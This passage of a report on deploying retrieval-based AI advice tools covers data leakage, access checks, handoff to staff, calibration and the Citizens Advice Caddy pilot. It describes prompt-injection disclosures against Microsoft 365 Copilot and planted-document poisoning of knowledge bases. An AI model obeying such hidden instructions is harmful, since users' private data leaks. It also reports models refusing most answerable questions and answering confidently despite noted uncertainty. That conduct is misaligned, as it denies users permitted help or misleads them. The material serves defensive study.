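Private content can reach the wrong user without any attacker, as in the case of the housing charity. This can also happen in group conversations, where one member may have access to a file that the others do not. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that, before giving the model any text, the software should check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer.

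### Two disclosures about Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses an employee's work emails, files and chats to answer questions. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that meant an outsider's email could make Copilot leak private data without the employee clicking anything. Aim's researchers had reported the flaw in January, according to Willison (2025). SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* lists chat logs, OneDrive files, SharePoint content and Teams messages among the data at risk. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything and said no attacker had used it.

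Copilot's strict permission rules did not prevent this attack because the employee was entitled to see the files and Copilot was working on the employee's behalf. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that the attack worked by changing how Copilot interpreted what it read.

The same team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more flaws on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click too. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one unread email was again enough to expose confidential data, which could leave through images, files that Copilot created or its tool for running code. Microsoft's defences against prompt injection blocked none of the three. Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the one in the code tool on 17 September and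 the other two in mid-November, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

Microsoft has far more security staff than most deployers, and its filters still missed these attacks. A smaller deployer should assume that some hidden instructions will reach the model, and limit what those instructions can do.

### How far to trust the evaluations

There are many studies of defences, but their results are probably too favourable. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, and 108 of them reported that their method improved protection. Researchers nearly always tested their own defence. Only 11 studies let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies, and 51 allowed a single question.

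These studies also measure "protection" in different ways. One may test whether the system copies confidential wording, and another whether it retrieves a forbidden file. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a filter that removed copied phrases from answers. It cut copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker using three questions still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from one model. A vendor could therefore claim "zero leakage" for a product that still reveals a client's diagnosis in different words.

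### Control over who can add documents

The simplest protection against planted documents is to let only a few people publish to the knowledge base and have a second person approve changes to sensitive topics. GOV.UK Chat already has much of this protection because it searches guidance that the government publishes. The risk is greater for a product that indexes public forums, shared folders or incoming mail. Even with publishing controls, hostile text can still get in through a dishonest employee, a stolen account or an approved page that includes outsiders' comments.

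Automatic filters can screen new documents, but their results vary widely. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that detects unnatural wording. On one collection it missed essentially all the planted texts from all nine attacks, while on another it caught nearly all those from three attacks. Liu and colleagues' survey cites a guardrail that caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but the attackers in that test did not adapt to it. Document detectors missed up to about 96% of planted texts when attackers had inside knowledge of the retriever.

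*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its design let no planted text through on four collections. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the design's own developers and covers only the attacks they tried. *RAGuard* (2026) is more explicit about its scope. It addresses false factual claims and lists several other kinds of attack its evaluation does not cover.

Another method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers, so one false document has less influence. Zhang and colleagues note that it fails when more than half of the retrieved texts are planted.

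### Records of origin

A record of origin lists each document's source, owner and version, along with who added it and when. The software should copy these details to every chunk of the document. The product can then restrict a search to approved sources, and staff can find everything that a stolen account added.

Arceo and Narsing attach ownership labels when a document enters the system, because adding them later risks mixing different groups' data. Their security guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody can change them. In practice, some labels will be wrong. Liu and colleagues cite work on one kind of retrieval system whose defences remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels were randomly corrupted. Even a perfect record shows only where a document came from, not whether a trusted author was right.

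### Access checks at retrieval time

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested access checks on 300 artificial documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal departments. Users tried 300 times to find another department's documents, and 90 more times with wording meant to override the system's instructions.

| Test | Without access checks | With access checks |
|---|---|---|
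| Ordinary questions about another department's documents | 98–100% exposed text | 0% |
| Questions with override wording | 62–80% exposed text | 0% |

Ordinary relevance ranking, not the override wording, exposed the text in the second row. With the checks on, the wording made no difference because a fixed rule outside the model decided which documents the search could return. The checks added about 19 milliseconds, while a commercial model takes several seconds to write an answer.

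The test's small size matters less than it would for a trained classifier, because a fixed rule gives the same result each time. The result depends instead on whether the login system identifies the user's department correctly, the ownership labels are accurate and the database applies its filters as written. Liu and colleagues cite another evaluation in which database rules reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The two tests' leakage rates before the check was added differ too much to indicate the risk in ordinary use, but both tests support putting the check in the database.

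The timing of the check also matters. Some products search everything and then discard what the user isn't allowed to see. The survey cites a 2026 test by Namboothiri in which this arrangement exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing report no leakage even when filtering came after the search. The results probably differ because Namboothiri counted text that the search fetched before the check, while Arceo and Narsing counted text returned after it. The difference matters because a re-ranker or log between the search and the check would receive the private text. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarises Namboothiri's argument that the check must therefore come before any component that learns from data.

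Filtering after the search can also leave the user with few or no results, because other departments' chunks may fill the top five and then be discarded. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, recall at 5 fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks to 0.002 with 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoided this loss. Another option is a separate index for each role, but this stores a chunk once for every role that shares it (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026, *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*).

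A language model is a poor choice for deciding what a user may read. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.89 for an AI filter that judged access by the user's role, and 0.93–0.94 for a simple fixed filter. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) places the decision in a gate that never reads the user's request, so the wording of the request cannot affect it. Newer models do follow access rules well when given explicit steps. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a checklist brought every model tested to 97.2–100% success on tasks that required authorisation before reading. Such a checklist is useful as a second layer of protection, but even a 1% failure rate would be too high for medical records.

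Access checks do not stop EchoLeak-style attacks, in which the user has permission to see the stolen files. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that they also do not stop attacks through low-security documents, which anyone may retrieve and which can contain hidden instructions. The checks also do not prevent a model from working out a restricted fact from permitted ones, a risk that *Permit* (2026) raises.

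### Separating reading from acting

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops an attacker from using hostile text to steal private data. A product that searches only public guidance has few private documents to steal, although users may still type personal details into the conversation.

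A product that needs all three should not let the model that reads untrusted text act on its own. The model can propose an email or a change to a case file, while separate software checks whether the user is allowed to take that action and asks them to confirm it. Arceo and Narsing warn that tools often run with the product's permissions instead of the user's, which can expose data the user could not open directly. They recommend running tools and checks on the deployer's server. In their tests, checks controlled by the user's device also reduced leakage to zero, but someone who tampered with the device could skip them. Moving the work to the server added about three seconds.

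Separation limits the damage, but it doesn't make the answer reliable. A hidden instruction can still make the model give a wrong deadline, and a user who trusts the product may act on it.

### Limits on links and tools

Links and images need particular care because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Amazon fixed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by not displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). An advice product can't easily do that, since users need links to check the answers. Instead, it can build each link from the record of the page it retrieved and remove any address the model writes. It can also block external images.

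A list of trusted sites gives limited protection because attacks can run through the trusted sites themselves. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes SearchLeak, a flaw that researchers at Varonis found and Microsoft has since mitigated. The attack started with a link to a real Microsoft address, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag it. One of the ReLeak flaws also passed data through Microsoft's Bing service.

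The same caution applies to tools. Faisal links the ReLeak flaws to abilities that Copilot had gained, such as writing files and running code. A product that answers questions about benefits probably needs neither, and switching them off removes those routes. The evidence for these limits comes mainly from such incidents, which show leak routes that designers missed but don't measure how often a given limit would work.

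### Logs, tracing and removal

The search logs that staff use to diagnose ordinary wrong answers can also help them stop hostile text and leaks from causing further bad answers, though logs cannot prevent the first one. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a method for finding the exact planted words, depends on these logs. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends also recording the user's identity and the permission decision, with its reason. Such logs can contain private text, so they need their own access checks.

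Zhang and colleagues built RAGOrigin, a tool that traces a wrong answer reported by a user to planted texts in the knowledge base. It goes through small groups of texts in order of their similarity to the user's question and tests whether each group reproduces the wrong answer. It stops once enough groups have failed. It then scores every text it has examined on its similarity to the question, its relevance in meaning and how strongly it leads a model towards the wrong answer. Finally, it divides the texts into two clusters by each text's average score and treats the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

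In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the good texts it examined and missed under 1% of the planted ones. After the team removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing took about two seconds per case. RAGForensics, an earlier tool from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses a language model to identify the responsible texts. Instructions in the planted texts misled that model too, and in one attack the tool missed 79% of the planted texts in one collection and 87% in another.

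These results assume that someone notices the wrong answer and reports it honestly. A user who believes a false deadline won't report it, and an attacker could report a correct answer to get a good page removed. Staff should check a flagged document against its original source before deleting it, though they can exclude it from search while they check.

Deleting a document may not erase its text, because some databases only mark the vectors of its chunks as deleted. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which software could recover part of the text from such vectors until the operator rebuilt the index. The deployer also needs to rebuild the index after deleting a client's file that should never have been in the collection. Rebuilding hardly matters for a planted falsehood once the search ignores it.

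## Deciding when to pass a question to a person

A product that has staff available can pass them a doubtful question instead of answering or blocking it. Too many handoffs waste staff time and keep users waiting, while too few leave users with wrong answers. The right number depends on how harmful each outcome is and how well the system can estimate its own chance of error.

### A rule based on costs

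Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and D the cost of a handoff, including staff time and the user's wait. Let h be the share of handed-over questions that staff get wrong. If the system's answer has a chance p of being wrong, answering automatically costs pW on average. A handoff costs D + hW, assuming that a mistake by staff does the same harm. Answering is therefore cheaper when

pW < D + hW, which means p < D/W + h.

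Suppose a wrong answer costs £200, the staff work for each handoff costs £8, and staff err 3% of the time. A handoff then costs £14 on average, £8 for the work and £6 for staff errors. An answer from the system costs the same on average if its chance of error is 7% (8/200 + 0.03 = 0.07), so the system should answer only when its estimated chance of error is below that.

The limit depends on W, the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs £20, the limit is 43%. If a wrong appeal deadline costs £2,000, it is 3.4%. The limit never falls below h, the staff error rate, however large W is, because staff who are wrong 3% of the time can't improve on a system that is wrong 2% of the time. A product that applies one limit to every question will send staff too many trivial questions and too few serious ones.

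The rule also assumes that p is known, but the system has only an estimate. For example, a system with the original costs might receive 1,000 questions and have a 2% chance of error on 700 of them, 10% on 200 and 30% on 100.

| System's estimate of its error | Answered automatically | Wrong answers, from system and staff | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 700 | 23 | £7,000 |
| Half the true chance | 900 | 37 | £8,200 |
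| A fifth of the true chance | 1,000 | 64 | £12,800 |

Sending all 1,000 questions to staff would cost £14,000, so severe overconfidence removes most of the saving from automation. Coverage rises as the estimates get worse, which is a good reason to be wary of a vendor that advertises only high coverage.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the reject option, which lets a program leave a case unsorted, to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule for using it. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and an unsorted case as a smaller loss c, the program should choose a label only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the program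 answers if that chance is above 0.8. It answers whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96, so its estimates need to be accurate mainly near 0.8. Chow's rule is the same as the cost rule when staff never make mistakes (h = 0) and c = D/W.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different categories. An advice product has another reason to set thresholds by topic, because mistakes have worse consequences on some topics than on others.

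*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a case could belong to more than one category, from novelty rejection, where it is unlike the training data. An advice product can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. It should send staff a novel question, such as one about a benefit that started yesterday, because further details from the user won't help.

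It can be hard to quantify how bad a wrong answer or a handoff is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. In selective classification, the deployer instead sets a maximum selective risk, which is the share of answered cases that are wrong, and the system answers as many cases as it can within that limit.

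Each threshold gives a value for coverage and a value for selective risk, and these pairs form a risk–coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a program that sorts pictures into ten categories and is right about 94% of the time when it labels every picture. Its error rate was 4.9% at 96% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage. They set each threshold using about 5,000 labelled pictures, which guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the true error rate would stay within the bound. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy means little unless the vendor also states the coverage.

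A deployer can also fix the coverage and minimise the risk, which suits a small team. If staff in the example above could take only 100 of the 1,000 questions, they should get the 100 with a 30% chance of error.

Both approaches leave out the person's own mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, accounted for them in an approach they named learning to defer. In their example, a model is unreliable at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment, but the doctor is even less reliable, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They also warn that if the person is biased against a group, deferring that group's cases more often makes the outcome less fair.

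*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that the best rule is to defer whenever the model is no more likely than the expert to be right on that case, provided that mistakes by either do equal harm and consulting the expert is free. It also allows a cost for consulting the expert, and dividing the costs in the rule above by W gives the same form, the expert's error plus D/W. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) multiplies the expert's error by a weight, which a deployer could use if staff mistakes do less harm, perhaps because a follow-up call often corrects them.

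In this theory, h varies from question to question. If staff are wrong 1% of the time about rent arrears and 10% of the time about a benefit introduced last month, the limits are 5% and 14%. A deployer that rents its language model usually can't retrain it around the strengths of its staff, the way Mozannar and Sontag train their classifiers. It could train a small separate model to decide who answers, if it has records of which staff answers were right. The evidence for learning to defer comes mostly from classification tasks, often with simulated experts, so it is less certain how well the method works for written advice.

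### Calibration

An estimate of the chance of error is calibrated if it matches the error rate over many cases. For example, about 5% of the answers that a system gives a 5% chance of error should be wrong. A deployer can correct miscalibrated estimates by having staff check a sample of answers. If 20% of the answers with a 5% estimate are wrong, the product should treat that estimate as a 20% chance of error.

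This repair works only if correct answers already tend to score higher than wrong ones. A system that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but no one can use its scores to choose which questions to pass to a person.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their confidence in their responses to questions with deliberately flawed source text. The models gave the highest possible rating to more than 73% of responses, although only 40–69% were correct. No threshold can separate right from wrong among responses with the same score, and recalibration would only lower the score for all of them.

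### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use a set of checked examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe a version that removes doubtful claims from an answer:

1. The deployer collects n questions and has the claims in the system's answers marked true or false.
2. Software scores each claim, for example by how well the source text supports it.
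3. For each question, it finds the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true.
4. It sorts these n cut-offs and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate that the deployer accepts.
5. In use, the product keeps only claims that score above the chosen cut-off.

With 99 questions and α at 10%, the product uses the 90th cut-off. This guarantees that at least 90% of answers will contain no false claim. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to deciding whether to answer at all, with a bound on the hallucination rate. A product could pass to staff the questions that such a system declines.

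The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the checked questions and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new benefit, a different group of users or a replacement model can break this assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or distracting material was added, so a deployer has to match the checked examples closely to current use. They also assumed that the search had found enough text to answer the question, so their findings do not cover many of the errors in real products.

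The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about housing and 100 are about immigration. If 95% of the housing answers and 45% of the immigration answers are free of false claims, the product meets its 90% target exactly. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) cites a proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for each kind of case without further assumptions. A deployer can calibrate separately for a few important topics, but each topic needs its own set of checked examples.

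An answer with no claims left still counts as free of false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often left empty or useless answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) adds a second guarantee, on how often the system gives an informative answer. Buyers should ask about this guarantee too.

### Whether models decline when they should

The simplest deferral signal is the model's own statement that it can't answer. Several benchmarks test how often models make it when they should.

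*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, more than 35,000 of which had no definite answer. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram, but not its weight, and asks how much to give. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer. In the two models compared with their ordinary versions, training for step-by-step reasoning reduced correct abstention by an average of 24%. The reasoning models sometimes noted the uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models showed internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but still answered it.

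Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The searchable collection contained wiki pages up to 31 March 2025. It held the answers to 700 questions, while the answers to another 300 concerned features that the wiki documented later. The table gives averages over 40 configurations, because the team ran some models both with and without extended reasoning.

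| | No search | One search | Up to two further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined, of unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search helped a lot, but letting the model request more text reversed part of that gain and barely improved accuracy. Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to whether a model correctly declined to answer.

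Retrieving related pages apparently helped models see what was missing when neither the documents nor the models' training could answer a question. This seems to conflict with Joren and colleagues' finding that retrieval made models decline less often, but their questions all had known answers.

Many of the failures were denials rather than invented facts. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. The game had added the item after the collection's cut-off. An advice product could likewise tell a user that a new benefit doesn't exist. A deferral rule triggered by "I don't know" would not catch such a denial.

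Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models on source text that they had made ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or otherwise inadequate. Models had to decline to answer and give the right reason. The best score was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. Some of the failures were correct refusals with the wrong reason. The reason matters in practice because a contradiction between pages should be referred to staff rather than prompt a question to the user. GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the cases it should have declined, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. If a product had used these refusals to decide when to involve staff, it would have sent them most of the questions the model could have handled.

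Training models specifically to decline also leads them to decline answerable questions. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, one such model declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Results are better on narrow tasks. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three model families identified unanswerable questions with F1 scores above 0.88 when they had to copy a passage from the text or reply "No answer". *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis still runs. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. The test helps in choosing a model, but deployers still have to measure how that model behaves with their own documents.

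### Confidence, agreement and search scores

A product can also estimate the chance of error from signals not stated in the answer, such as the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this signal on five small open models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, measures of confidence scored 0.64–0.84 at separating right from wrong answers to answerable questions. They scored only 0.49–0.58 at recognising questions with a false premise, which were taken from real users' posts on a Reddit forum. A user who asks how to extend a deadline that doesn't exist is therefore likely to get an answer with as high a confidence score as any other.

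Asking the models directly was hardly better. Their ratings of their own answers scored 0.54–0.58, and their judgments of whether the question's premise was sound scored 0.64–0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth. When Wagner instructed models to check premises before answering, they objected to sound and false premises alike. Signals from the models' internal calculations did better, at 0.69–0.78, but companies that rent a commercial model usually can't see them.

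Wagner recommends separate limits for wrong answers and for answers to questions that should not be answered. With one of the models, two thresholds met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. However, the limit for wrong answers was 50%, which is far too high for an advice product. Larger models might give better signals.

A product can also ask the model the same question several times and defer to a person if the answers differ in meaning. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that their method of checking whether answers match declined fewer questions than a method based on word probabilities when answers were long, and performed about the same when they were short. Wagner cites a 2026 study by Phillips and colleagues, which found that the spread of a model's possible answers was not enough on its own for safe deferral.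 In a retrieval product, every attempt may use the same outdated page, so the answers agree but are all wrong. Each extra attempt also adds to the cost.

Text can score high in a search without answering the question, so the search scores a product already has may be a poor guide to when to pass a question to a person. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft*, the top five results included text that was related to the player's situation but lacked the fact needed to answer. Adding both query rewriting and re-ranking made all 12 models in that comparison decline correctly less often, possibly because the text looked more relevant. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the models' behaviour and not a cut-off on the search score. Joren and colleagues' check for sufficient context is a better test of the retrieved text, and a groundedness score can help assess the answer.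 Chen, Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to compare claims with a source matched or beat language models' confidence ratings, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Topics, crisis words and requests for a person

A topic rule passes all questions on certain topics to a person, however confident the model is. A deployer might choose topics where a mistake would be serious, such as deportation or overdose. The rule doesn't need to predict whether the model's answer is wrong, but it can fail if the software misclassifies the topic, so it needs its own test of sensitivity, meaning the share of questions on those topics that it catches.

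Topic rules can also change a confidence threshold. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a research assistant that asks a person to confirm a decision when its guardrails' confidence falls below 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the setting. High-risk keywords push the system towards the stricter settings. A cut-off of 0.8 allows a 20% chance of error. For a product with £8 handoffs and staff who err 3% of the time, that makes sense only if a wrong answer costs no more than about £47. The reported safety gains are for the whole set of guardrails, so they don't show whether these cut-offs are good ones.

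Crisis words are a topic rule for urgent danger. As with harm guardrails, a deployer can use a fixed list or a trained classifier.

A user's request for a person is the easiest handoff trigger to justify, because the product doesn't have to estimate anything. But a request is probably a poor signal that the product has made an error. Some people will ask because their case is complicated, and others because they dislike chatbots. Most wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* contained no hedge, so users often have no reason to suspect they need help.

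### Triggers in mental-health chatbots

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries, in which the chatbots used several kinds of trigger.

| Chatbot | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emohaa | A classifier detects suicide risk | Starts a crisis protocol |
| Assistant by Vossen and colleagues | The user raises a high-risk topic | Bypasses ChatGPT and shows fixed text with crisis lines |
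| Clare R | A filter flags possible harm, erring towards false alarms | Sends content to human reviewers |
| TeaBot | A classifier has low confidence | Declines to answer |
| Therabot | None needed | Clinicians supervise every response |

The most common response to a crisis was to direct the user to a helpline or emergency service, which may be the right advice but doesn't pass the conversation to staff. Most studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

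Developers rarely tested whether the triggers worked. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that the accuracy of crisis detection before launch was "largely unexplored or unreported". Only two studies formally monitored harmful events, and none defined what counted as one. In the Therabot trial, clinicians stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate responses such as medical advice. They could do so because they were supervising everything. A classifier for crisis language would have been unlikely to flag medical advice.

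Five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. This protected the participants, but it also removed most of the cases a crisis trigger is meant to catch, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the trigger works. When developers tested HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot, with simulated suicidal messages, the chatbot gave general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. HopeBot relied on written instructions to GPT-3.5, an old model. The review covers research published up to July 2025 and includes few commercial products. Newer products may be better, but their developers still need to provide evidence of this.

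### The confident wrong answer

Most of these triggers depend on some sign of doubt or danger, and a confident wrong answer to an ordinary question may show neither. The council tenant's question about the heating grant, for example, would probably trigger none of them.

| Signal | Reading for the tenant's question |
|---|---|
| Search score | 0.96 for the top result |
| Groundedness check | The text supports the answer |
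| Model's confidence | High, because the rule is clear |
| Repeated answers | The same each time, from the same three chunks |
| Topic rule | Heating grants are not on the list |
| Crisis words | None |
| Request for a person | None, because the answer looks complete |

The tenant gets the wrong answer, and the product's coverage figure counts it as a success. All the signals miss the error because the exception never reached the model, so combining them wouldn't help much.

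Staff also won't discover the problem from the questions the system defers, because it answered this one itself. The deployer needs staff to check a random sample of the questions the system answered alone, which also provides the true error rates for calibration. Once staff find the missing exception, they can add a rule that makes the product ask grant applicants who their landlord is and defer the question if the landlord is a public authority, regardless of the model's confidence.

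## Making staff review and handoff work

A staff member who receives a doubtful question may still get it wrong, especially if the product has already drafted an answer. They may also be too busy to reply in time, or lack the authority to fix the user's problem. These difficulties can arise whether staff approve every answer or the product passes on only some questions.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

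Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on matters such as benefits, debt and energy bills. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains why one part of the network built an AI assistant. Trainee advisers with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, who identified the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand grew, supervisors couldn't keep up, and clients waited longer.

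The branch covering Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed Caddy with the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). It works like this:

1. A client describes a problem to an adviser.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's usual chat software.
3. Caddy searches two trusted sources, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts a response with links.
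4. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any edits in a box, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. If the supervisor approves the draft, Caddy sends it to the adviser along with the supervisor's comments.
6. The adviser explains the answer to the client, adapting it to what the client needs to understand.

The adviser and the supervisor can therefore both catch an error before it reaches the client, but the adviser is less likely to, because they are often a trainee who asked because they did not know the answer. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), about a similar tool for staff at England's education department, advises that users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers. With Caddy, this is mostly the supervisor's job.

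According to SCVO's *Building Caddy*, when an audience member at a talk asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the role a crucial safeguard. The role also has a regulatory purpose, because organisations that give immigration advice in Britain need accreditation, and the supervisor's approval brings Caddy's drafts under the office's accreditation.

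### What the trials measured

Citizens Advice piloted Caddy in six offices for four to six weeks. Stanford Law School reports that supervisors approved 80% of the drafts and that response times fell from 10 minutes to 4, a 60% drop that it gives as 50%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) reports a different measure, the average length of a phone call, which fell from 8 minutes to 4.

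i.AI's project page, *Caddy*, also reports a randomised trial in which 80% of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and advisers received them in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as those without it to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve clients' issues. The matching figures suggest that the pilot and the trial shared at least some data, so they should not count as two independent results.

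UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls, and that the last figure means advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the issue. Random assignment makes it likely that Caddy caused the difference in what advisers reported, but an adviser who confidently passes on a wrong answer also counts as a success on both measures. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

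*i.AI's approach to evaluation* separates tests of the accuracy of a tool's outputs from studies of its effect on users. The published results for Caddy are mostly about its effect on users. The closest they come to measuring accuracy is the approval rate.

### Approval and correctness

The 80% approval rate may differ from the share of Caddy's drafts that were correct, although Stanford Law School treats the two as the same. A supervisor might reject a correct draft because it is incomplete or badly worded, or approve a wrong one because it looks plausible.

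| Of 1,000 drafts | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 900 | 700 |
| Correct drafts approved | 790 | 650 |
| Wrong drafts approved | 10 | 150 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Approved drafts that are wrong | 1% | 19% |

Service A has a better model and better reviewers than the other service, yet both could advertise an 80% approval rate. A deployer could tell them apart by asking specialists to answer a random sample of questions without seeing the drafts. Comparing the specialists' answers with the approved ones would give an error rate for the whole process, including the supervisor's review.

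The distinction becomes more important if some answers skip review, as Citizens Advice plans. Some advisers wanted to approve responses themselves in low-risk cases, and the team was exploring this for experienced advisers. It also hoped to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor. If that worked, Caddy might eventually answer the public's basic questions directly.

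These plans would ease the supervisors' workload, and reusing good answers makes sense. But an answer that was right for fifty clients can be wrong for the next, as with the council tenant who is ineligible for the heating grant because of who their landlord is. Each stored answer therefore needs a note of whom it covers, and the software should withdraw it when a source page changes. Letting advisers approve answers themselves is riskier because the only person checking the answer is the one who wanted it. If Citizens Advice allows this, supervisors should still check a random sample of the self-approved answers.

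### What people do with wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated suggestion too much weight compared with other evidence. It leads people to follow wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the system did not point them out (errors of omission).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task with student volunteers. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, those using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it and the participants had learned in training that the instruments were reliable.

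Experienced professionals do better than students, but they can still be misled by wrong advice. In *Automation Bias: Empirical Results Assessing Influencing Factors* (2014), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt asked 26 general practitioners to choose prescriptions for 20 invented patients, first alone and then after seeing computer advice that was sometimes wrong. The doctors did better overall with the advice, which turned a wrong prescription into a right one in 13.1% of cases, but it also turned a right one into a wrong one in 5.2%.

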